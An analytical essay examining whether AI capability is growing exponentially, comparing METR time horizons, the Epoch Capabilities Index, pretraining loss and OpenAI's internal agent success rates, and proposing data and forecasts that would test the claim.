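The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when the loss of OpenAI's models fell abruptly but the broad indices stayed on trend. In a note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. They suggested that models differ in how much they gain from producing many tokens. Loss measures each prediction separately, while the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, measure the answer a model gives after working through a problem. A model could therefore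 get much better at each prediction without its final answers improving as much. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research.

From 2024 to 2025 the index sped up while OpenAI's training loss barely moved. In 2026 the loss fell seven times as fast, but neither the ECI nor the MCI showed a matching acceleration. The loss was therefore not a reliable guide to how fast capability was growing in either period.

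### From computing to capability

People sometimes support the claim of exponential progress with charts of the computing used to train models, which has indeed grown exponentially. What that growth achieves depends on how computing turns into results. Since 2017, several groups of researchers have found that pretraining loss falls roughly as a power law. As an invented example, let

*L* = 0.6 + 0.4 · *F*^(−0.1)

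Here *L* is the loss and *F* is the computing used in training, as a multiple of the starting amount. The 0.6 is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because some of the text is unpredictable. Multiplying *F* by 1,024 halves the remaining 0.4, so the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.8.

For the capability score, Ho and colleagues found a relation that is linear in the logarithm of computing:

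*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

The constant *b* represents the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated *k* from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, or nine ECI points.

The table shows the results of these formulas if training compute grows fourfold every year and the algorithms never improve. The last column uses the time-horizon formula.

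| Year | Computing | Loss | Points gained on the ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.948 | 6 | 2.4 times as long |
| 2 | 16 | 0.903 | 11 | 5.6 times |
| 3 | 64 | 0.864 | 17 | 13 times |
| 4 | 256 | 0.830 | 22 | 31 times |
| 5 | 1,024 | 0.800 | 28 | 74 times |

The loss falls by 0.052 in the first year and only 0.030 in the fifth, even though computing grows by the same factor each year. The index rises in a straight line. The time horizon grows exponentially, but it doubles about every ten months, while computing doubles every six. We can't infer from the growth in computing which of these shapes capability follows, and a thousandfold increase in computing produces far less than a thousandfold improvement on any of the three measures.

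By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's bend looks more like a recovery than a new steady state. Under a power law, making the loss fall seven times as fast from any given level takes about seven times as many doublings of computing per year. If computing had been doubling once a year, it would have to grow more than a hundredfold a year. That could happen during a few months of catching up, but it would be hard to sustain.

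Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. Ho and colleagues held *k* fixed, tracked the rise in *b*, and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given capability score has fallen about sixfold a year. This figure is very uncertain. The estimate is fourfold using LLaMA 2 alone and twentyfold using LLaMA 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much. Their model also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale, which they had too little data to test.

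The paper's central estimate is that algorithms contributed about 0.30 of the 0.55 units gained each year. The remaining 0.25 would require computing to grow 4.5-fold a year. With unchanged algorithms, gaining all 0.55 would require it to grow about 26-fold a year. By the same paper's formula, the time horizon grew 7.6-fold a year over that period, so even this exponentially growing measure grew far more slowly than computing and algorithms combined.

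Charts of training compute alone are especially unhelpful for understanding the most recent progress. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people often overestimate the figure. METR is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute. Extrapolating Anthropic's training compute would therefore not have predicted the steeper rise in its index after October 2025.

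## Comparing benchmark growth with real work

Time horizons, the ECI and pretraining loss all come from tests. Evidence that models have improved at a similar rate on real work would make the general claim much stronger, but few companies publish such evidence, and it is hard to compare with test scores.

### What a benchmark task leaves out

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with a clear goal and automatic scoring. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code, and that most jobs involve dealing with other people. For example, someone asked to speed up a slow program may first have to find out who depends on it and which results must not change.

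Missing context lowers a model's time horizon in two ways. The model fails more often, and the human time assigned to each task is shorter, because people who already have the context work faster. METR's engineers worked 5 to 18 times faster on their own code than contractors did, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

### Code that passes its tests

Automatic scoring also misses problems that would matter to an employer. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and scored the code in two ways. First, it ran tests written by the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Second, it used holistic scoring, in which a reviewer checks everything a maintainer would care about, including test coverage, formatting and general code quality. A change passed this review only if it had no problems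 in any of these areas.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, with a 95% interval of 19% to 57%. When METR (2025) reviewed a subset of its submissions by hand, none was good enough to add to the project without changes. The core of the code often worked, but a maintainer would still have had to tidy it up or write more tests.

A model scores much lower when it must meet every requirement at once. If it met each of five independent requirements 80% of the time, it would meet all five on 33% of tasks. Raising each rate to 95% would bring the total to 77%. The share of tasks that meet every requirement can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly, and we can't infer the rate of growth from a score of zero for one model from early 2025.

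METR later asked maintainers to judge AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. The comparison slightly disadvantages the agents, because they couldn't revise their code after a review as a human contributor normally would.

Even so, if maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, the growth rate would not change, just as it doesn't when every human time is too long by the same factor. The benchmark overstates growth only if maintainers are accepting a smaller share over time.

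### Success rates inside OpenAI

The most detailed figures from real work come from OpenAI, whose researchers delegate tasks to coding agents throughout the day. In a September 2026 report, OpenAI described using an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded. The company grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

OpenAI updated the method for its November report. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the new figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last column shows them as odds.

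| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 2.9-fold |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 3.6-fold |

Taken at face value, the odds doubled about every 4.6 months for the shorter tasks and every 3.8 months for the longer ones. On METR's tasks, using the earlier slope of 0.6, the odds double about every 4.2 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents therefore seem to have improved on delegated work about as quickly as frontier models have on METR's newest tests, but data from two dates can't show whether the growth was exponential.

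Success rates varied widely by type of work, which the averages don't show. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but on only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The other 75% includes tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) overstates the problem when it reports a 75% failure rate.

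In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one such intervention. An agent that needs one correction during a day-long task may still save its user most of the day, but in OpenAI's November figures that task counts the same as one the agent never finished.

### Why delegation blurs the trend

METR gives every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. OpenAI cautions that its figures therefore don't isolate changes in capability. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) likewise notes that either stronger models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the rise.

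An invented example, in which researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, shows how much this can matter. The table compares one starting point with three possible outcomes a few months later.

| | Success at monitoring | Success at inference code | Monitoring as a share of tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 10% | 50% | 35% |
| Same agents, easier requests | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
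| Better agents, same requests | 79% | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Better agents, harder requests | 79% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

A reader cannot tell from the last column alone whether agents got better or requests got easier. In the bottom row, agents have improved at both jobs, but the overall rate has hardly changed.

The bias in OpenAI's data could raise or lower the success rate. Researchers who learn which requests tend to fail will stop making them, which raises it. But OpenAI also says its researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level work, which would lower it. Grouping tasks by human time accounts for the extra length but not for other differences in the work, since three hours of monitoring a run and three hours of writing inference code fall into the same group.

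Anthropic's internal measure has a similar problem. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The share can rise because Claude has become more capable or because staff delegate more to it, and Claude produced some of the ratings the figure is based on.

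Agent usage figures are even further from measuring ability. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent computing a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 by October. The increase could reflect better agents, but OpenAI also mentions moves to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave.

### Naam's comparison

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart, and the forecasts people build on it, greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He converts the ECI scores of OpenAI's and Google's models into METR horizons, as Ho and colleagues did with their formula, and compares them with the horizons that each company's internal data implies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those from internal data for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

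Other versions of the comparison give larger gaps. Extending the frontier to 1 September 2026 in the same way gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (implying about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). For the original AI 2027 scenario, Naam's ratios are 111 and 114.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on that model, Google finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. It says AI is automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. This judgment covers the whole research process, so it can't confirm or refute a time horizon of nine minutes.

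One of the three objections Naam records is that the ECI might not be the ideal measure. This weakens his largest ratios, because by Ho and colleagues' formula an error of five ECI points changes a horizon by a factor of about two. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours also corresponds to a 50% horizon of roughly 130 hours, more than three times the working week that Faisal reported for recent models in November.

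This objection doesn't much weaken the smaller ratios. A model's 50% horizon is usually about five times its 80% horizon, so if GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 80% horizon should be about eight hours. That is 40 times Naam's implied 12 minutes for OpenAI, so a comparison that doesn't use the ECI gives a gap of about the same size.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, which he criticises. METR's review in the autumn could not supply the missing data. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

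The ratios of 33 and 41 compare the test results of OpenAI's and Google's models with the results of work inside the same companies. Anthropic's agents may well do better at real research than OpenAI's, but that can't explain these ratios.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes ask for impossible things, such as finding a bug that doesn't exist, while METR repairs or removes tasks that turn out to be broken. If 10% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. If 15% were impossible, the factor would be five, and at 20% no agent could have an 80% horizon. The 50% horizon would fall by only about a fifth if 10% of requests were impossible.

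METR times people who are new to the work, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume its own researchers, who would get more done in each hour. If so, dividing the 33-fold gap by the 5-to-18-fold speed advantage of METR's engineers over newcomers leaves a gap of between two and seven. The 5-to-18-fold estimate comes from a handful of tasks at one small organisation and could be quite wrong for OpenAI, but it suggests that a large part of Naam's ratio reflects a difference in whose hours are counted.

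Naam's warning still applies to anyone who reads the chart as a measure of what an agent can do unaided in a real job, whether the missing factor is due to context, impossible requests or messier work.

### A gap in level or a gap in growth

A constant gap is a delay. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is five doublings, so real work would reach any given horizon about 18 months after the benchmark did, and it would still grow exponentially. Slower growth would make the gap widen:

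| Doubling time on real work | Gap now | Gap after one year | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33-fold | 33-fold | 33-fold |
| 7 months | 33-fold | About 100-fold | About 310-fold |
| 19 months | 33-fold | About 215-fold | About 1,400-fold |

Naam says the gap is widening. According to him, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. This part of his argument bears most directly on exponential growth, because a gap in level alone is compatible with such growth.

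OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Treat each group of tasks as having a single length in the middle of its range, about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A logistic curve through the two success rates for each month then gives a horizon:

| Success rate | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
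| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages therefore support both sides. The 50% horizon grew faster than METR's original trend but somewhat more slowly than its newest one. The 80% horizon barely changed, and its October figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply. The two growth rates differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the fitted curve. Extending a flatter curve back towards easy tasks predicts less improvement there.

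The 80% row, however, is very unreliable because it extends a curve drawn through tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months. The 50% row is more stable because October's value falls within the range of the data, but changes in delegation affect it too.

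Four months is also a short period for detecting a difference in growth. At METR's newest rate, a horizon would slightly more than double between June and October. A modest change in what researchers delegated, or in the share of impossible requests, could hide a doubling or falsely suggest one. OpenAI's data is good evidence that agents do much worse at real research than a simple reading of the benchmarks suggests, but weak evidence about whether they are improving more slowly.

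### Costly tasks and slow feedback

In METR's November 2026 results, Kinniment and colleagues likewise found that models performed worse on costlier tasks, but that their time horizons on those tasks doubled at a similar rate. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had also found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar pace.

METR has no comparable growth rate for work that depends on judgment. Models are weaker where feedback is slow or unclear, as in designing a useful evaluation. Newsroom America also gives the example of choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply there because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and even then it can be hard to tell a poor choice from bad luck.

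Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended evaluations. He was not surprised that models fell short on them and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

OpenAI's researchers described the same weakness in company interviews, according to The Rundown AI. They criticised agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", or large amounts of careless output. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

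This could be the start of rapid progress in research judgment, or people who knew what to look for may have picked a few good suggestions out of a great many. Remarks about two models can't show a rate of growth, and nobody has yet measured whether research judgment is improving exponentially.

### More code than software

Finished products are further removed from benchmarks than coding activity is. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads didn't rise to match.

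Part of the explanation may be that writing code is only one step towards a release. People also have to decide what to build, review the changes, test them with users and fix what breaks. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, making only the coding 2.8 times as fast allows 30% more releases in the same time, which is the increase the study found. The 36% was chosen to fit that result, but it isn't implausible.

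Further improvements in coding would then add less and less. Coding ten times as fast would allow 48% more releases, and a hundred times as fast, 55% more. Even if coding took no time at all, the gain would be only 56%. OpenAI expects something similar in its own research. As agents take over more of the work, the tasks they do worst will take up a larger share of researchers' effort, and the supply of computing may also hold back progress.

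The study therefore doesn't contradict exponential growth in coding ability. Under these assumptions, releases would level off even if coding speed kept doubling, and would rise quickly again only once AI could also do the reviewing, testing and deciding. Release counts reflect how much AI has changed the output of software teams so far, but they are a poor measure of how quickly models are improving.

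## Deciding whether the measures are independent and what data would test the claim

METR's time horizon, the ECI and Epoch AI's mathematics index all rose faster after 2024 than before. This counts as fewer than three independent confirmations of the general claim if one fault could have distorted all three measures, though people who believe the claim tend to count it as three.

Ho and colleagues' method of detecting a speed-up in the ECI gave a false alarm 38% of the time on artificial data. Suppose a second measure had the same false-alarm rate. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, both measures would give a false alarm together only 14% of the time. If the same fault caused both sets of errors, that figure would stay at 38%, and the second measure would add no evidence of a speed-up.

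When *n* equally accurate measures have errors with an average correlation of *r*, averaging them is as informative as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Ten measures are equivalent to ten independent measures if *r* is 0, about five if it is 0.1, and fewer than two if it is 0.5.

### What the measures have in common

| Measure | Tasks | Models | Human times | Can training on verifiable tasks raise it? |
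|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | METR's software tasks, scored automatically | Frontier releases | METR's, 29% of them estimates on TH1.1 | Yes |
| ECI | Dozens of benchmarks, with a lean towards mathematics and reasoning | The same releases and many weaker models | None, but converting scores into hours relies on METR's | Yes, on most of its benchmarks |
| Epoch AI's mathematics index | Competition problems and FrontierMath | The same releases | None | Yes |
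| UK government cybersecurity horizon | AISI's own hacking tasks | Frontier releases since late 2024 | AISI's, over a third of them measured | Yes |
| Office-task survey | Written tasks that workers rated | 41 models | Workers' estimates | Less directly |
| Pretraining loss | One company's own code | That company's models | None | No |
| Success on delegated work | Requests from OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's models | OpenAI's estimates | Partly |

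How independent two measures are depends on which error one is worried about. METR's human times are one of the chart's weakest points, but the ECI and the mathematics index don't use them, so a mistake in those times can't explain why all three measures sped up.

The measures overlap far more in the models they cover. Only 11 of the models METR measured on TH1.1 were the best available when they came out, and the other measures follow much the same releases. If OpenAI had held back its first reasoning model for six months, the speed-up would have appeared later in every series. The measures' agreement on the date of the speed-up is therefore close to a single observation.

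The measures also share tasks. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses benchmarks that also go into the ECI, and mock AIME problems appear both there and in METR's cross-domain study. Anthropic's AECI is a version of the ECI, so those two share a method.

Agreement between measures can also look stronger than it is when one of the numbers comes from a long calculation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025. Growth in computing didn't double, so she reasons that progress in algorithms must have sped up two- to threefold. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or four- to ninefold. She raises the estimate to roughly tenfold because ideas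 also get harder to find.

Cotra notes that this matches informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. But she also says substantially higher or lower figures are plausible, so reports of fivefold or twentyfold might also have seemed to match. If the index had sped up only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included all developers, the same steps up to the squaring would give about a threefold speed-up.

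### One kind of training and many benchmarks

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can grade the result. Benchmarks that are cheap to run also need automatic grading, and METR's tasks have "clear success criteria that can be automatically evaluated". People who write benchmarks or training exercises therefore look for similar problems. Epoch AI makes this point about its own finding, since the three metrics that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics.

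Suppose a new model's odds of success triple on tests of coding, mathematics and hacking. Its odds may have tripled on every kind of task, or general improvement may have raised them only 1.2-fold, with training on verifiable tasks multiplying them by another 2.5 on these tests. A fourth automatically scored test would show a tripling either way, so it couldn't distinguish between the two explanations. On a test of work that a computer can't grade, the odds would triple in the first case but rise only 1.2-fold in the second.

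Some of the most striking examples from outside METR's tasks are also limited to extremely well-specified work. In March 2026, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run), and to one that had moved a large game to another platform. These projects would take a person weeks or months. She thought agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on such work, while METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours. The examples show that the ability extends beyond METR's tasks, but also that how precisely a job is specified can matter as much as its length.

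As Kaplan notes, reinforcement learning can't affect pretraining loss, and OpenAI's loss hardly moved while progress on the benchmark measures sped up. That fits the idea that reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, but we can't tell from it whether models learned something narrow or something general from the training.

### Lewis's explanation of the 2024 speed-up

Lewis suspects that the speed-up in both the ECI and the time horizon comes partly from the tests. Around the time the first reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills these models are best at. Adding these benchmarks to the index makes reasoning models look further ahead than they would have on the older mix.

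His evidence is that newer benchmarks separate models more sharply. In the formula behind the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The ratio rises to about two without the statistical penalty that keeps the slopes small.

METR's task set also combines two kinds of test. The shortest tasks are single decisions, while an HCAST task may need many correct steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks. Lewis finds a bend in METR's scores at about 25% of tasks completed, roughly where the single decisions end. In his view, the ECI and the time horizon don't corroborate each other, because both began using reasoning tests on reasoning models.

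This is a good reason to doubt that two speed-ups are twice as much evidence as one, but it probably doesn't fully explain either. The ECI method adjusts for each benchmark's slope, so a steeper benchmark doesn't automatically inflate the index, but it does if the adjustment is too small. If the newer slopes are twice as steep and the method treats them as 1.5 times as steep, it exaggerates recent progress by about a third, which is less than the 90% speed-up Epoch AI estimated. The tilt towards reasoning skills could add to the exaggeration, but nobody has measured by how much.

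The timing doesn't fit the other half of the argument well. METR's single-decision tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and GPT-4 already had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023. A bend caused by moving from one kind of task to the other should have appeared by then, not in 2024. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes fits the 2024 date better, but it can't affect the ECI, which doesn't use human completion times.

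WeirdML V2 was the metric that showed no speed-up, but that result doesn't help us choose between Lewis's explanation and Epoch AI's explanation about training, since both would predict it.

### When a common cause is a real gain

A common cause is a problem for the general claim only if its effects are limited to the kind of task used in training. Through reinforcement learning on coding exercises, a model that learns to check its work, notice a dead end and start again might also become better at planning an experiment. Similarly, someone who takes up running will probably get better at cycling and swimming too, and those improvements are real even though they share a cause, a stronger heart.

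Researchers have looked for a general ability in models with factor analysis, a method that finds out how few underlying quantities can account for many test scores. The results usually favour one dominant factor:

- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that one component explained 90% of the variation in scores. In human intelligence tests, the usual figure is 40% to 60%.
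- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.
- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.56 in one study and 0.73 in another.

Not all benchmark scores are strongly correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that found eight factors underlying the scores. The paper also reports that its conclusion about benchmarks of economically useful work depends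 on whether it examines the structure of the scores or what they predict.

The correlations between benchmarks make it more plausible that models have something like general ability, but also mean that a tenth benchmark adds little evidence to the first nine. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong single factor partly as a defect of current testing, because so many benchmarks measure the same thing.

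Correlations between test scores also can't show that gains spread from one skill to another. Among children of different ages, shoe size and reading ability rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so their test scores would correlate even if developers had improved each skill separately. *One Capability or Many?* cites an analysis of 591 models in which the general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with model size. A better check would compare models of similar size and date. If those that are unusually good at coding for their generation are also unusually good at judging arguments, the gains probably spread. This check would need scores on work that computers can't grade, which standard benchmarks rarely include.

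### Data that would separate the explanations

| Data needed | Rival explanation it tests | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with measured human times | METR overestimates how long the hardest tasks take, which exaggerates recent growth | People finish them much faster than METR estimated |
| Private tasks unlike those used in training | Models have practised on similar problems | New models gain much less on the unfamiliar tasks |
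| Hard-to-verify fields, followed for several years | Fast progress is confined to work a computer can check | The odds of success grow much more slowly |
| Fixed tests, run on old and new models at equal cost | New benchmarks or larger budgets created the speed-up | The speed-up disappears |
| Real work with a fixed selection of tasks | People learned what to delegate, or progress on tests doesn't carry over | Success on the same requests barely rises |

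The main obstacle to measuring how long tasks take humans is money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost a million dollars. If the tasks took 200 hours, like the longest in TH2, the timing would take 20,000 hours and cost more than $6 million at the same rate. Both estimates assume that every attempt succeeds, but about half of the human attempts at HCAST tasks failed.

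Timing a sample of tasks would be much cheaper. METR researcher Barry found how far estimates and single timed attempts typically are from a task's true length. Given errors of that size, two successful attempts at each of 20 randomly chosen long tasks would show METR's average overestimate to within a factor of about 1.7. That is accurate enough to detect a threefold overestimate, which could account for much of the apparent acceleration in 2025. If each task took 32 hours, the successful attempts would take 1,280 hours and cost about $400,000. METR could also publish which attempts came from the same person, which would let ErnestScribbler test whether stronger people got the harder tasks.

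To rule out practice, private tasks would also have to come from kinds of work that companies have had little reason to turn into training exercises. All models might do badly on these tasks at first, but that wouldn't matter because the test compares models with each other. If one model's horizon were eight times as long as its predecessor's on METR's tasks but only twice as long on the unfamiliar ones, two of the three doublings would depend on familiarity with the type of task.

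For work without an automatic grader, experts could compare a model's answer with a person's without knowing which is which. Suppose they prefer the model's research plan in 20% of pairs one year, 50% the next and 80% the year after. The odds of preferring the model's plan then go from 0.25 to 1 to 4. They quadruple each year, which is exponential growth in a measure that doesn't use how long tasks take people. The human answers must stay the same each year, and the experts should rate old models' answers alongside new ones in case their standards change. METR's verbal ratings of AI-designed evaluations are a first step towards such a series.

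Running today's tests on old models would be the most direct check on Lewis's explanation, but it gets harder every year. METR couldn't run some older models on TH1.1 because they were no longer publicly available. It tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks just before OpenAI withdrew them. To keep this check possible, developers would need to keep old models running for researchers, even if they no longer sell access to them.

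Models should be compared at equal cost because a larger budget can improve results even when the model is no better. In the Lyptus Research study, a fivefold increase in the token limit lengthened one model's cybersecurity horizon by 1.8 doublings. If testers gave models five times as many tokens each year and every increase helped that much, the horizon would double about every seven months even if the models didn't improve. But a fixed budget can hide some growth, so testers would ideally publish results at several budgets.

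A company could test models on real work by drawing a random sample of its researchers' jobs before anyone decides which to give to an agent. It would save the files and instructions, then run every new model on the same jobs. If people attempted them too, the company could find out which were impossible. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. None of these measures uses a fixed set of jobs. But Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could run such a test, provided they are allowed to publish more of their evidence than METR could in its October assessment.

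### A test over twelve months

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 40 hours today and METR measures its successor in a year. The successor's horizon should be about 400 hours if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, about 130 hours if it doubles every seven months, and still near 40 hours if it plateaus.

The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than 12 times its lower end. The two exponentials differ only threefold after a year. One new model measured that imprecisely isn't enough to tell reliably which is right, and the starting point is also uncertain.

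Measuring several models at the beginning and several at the end would help. The table assumes that each model's error is as large as Opus 4.6's and that the errors are unrelated. The last column gives the chance that the result lands closer to one of the two exponentials when the other is true.

| Models in each group | 95% margin on the measured growth | Chance of picking the wrong exponential |
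|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6-fold either way | 27% |
| 3 | 2.8-fold | 14% |
| 5 | 2.2-fold | 8% |
| 10 | 1.8-fold | 3% |

In practice the errors are correlated, because models of similar ability succeed or fail on the same few long tasks. If the choice of tasks accounts for half the variance of the error, METR would have a 19% chance of picking the wrong exponential even with an unlimited number of models. It would therefore need more long tasks as well as more models. Waiting would also help, because after two years the exponentials differ more than ninefold, and a test with only one model in each group would pick the wrong one just 11% of the time.

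A horizon of 400 hours would be twice as long as the longest task reported for TH2. METR could avoid this problem by testing the 80% horizon instead, which is usually about a fifth as long. It would start near eight hours and reach 80 hours at the faster rate, which is within the range of the existing tasks.

The past year provides a rough test. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so the predictions for November 2026 were 50 hours at the faster rate, 16 at the slower rate and five for a plateau. Faisal reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly eightfold growth. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. If the interval for GPT-6 Astra is as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, the true growth could be from about twofold to 34-fold.

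That rules out a plateau but not the seven-month doubling time, and the change of task set adds more error. The trend METR fitted to several models on TH2 is more informative. Its reported interval for the doubling time is 2.1 to 4.9 months, which excludes seven.

### Scoring Cotra's forecast

A test is more convincing when someone records a prediction before seeing the result. Cotra did so on 14 January 2026, giving a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40. With less than four weeks of the year left, the best available figure is the working week Faisal reports, counted as 40 hours in the table.

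| Prediction for the end of 2026 | Hours | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as Cotra calculated it | Somewhat under 20 | At least 1 doubling too low |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

Her January median was the closest of the three. She was right to expect faster growth than the long-run trend implied, but her median was still too low, and the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 then seems to have led her to raise it too much. The outcome fell at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast. Accurate forecasts should produce a result at least that high one time in five, so this is no sign that her range was too narrow.

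The score is provisional for two reasons besides the date. METR replaced its task set 15 days after she made the forecast and again in November, so nobody knows exactly what the horizon would be on the tasks she had in mind. The uncertainty in the models' measured horizons is also large enough to move the result far up or down her range. A forecast for 2027 would be easier to score if it named the task set, the token budget and the rule for counting cheating, and if METR kept running new models on TH2 after introducing a successor.
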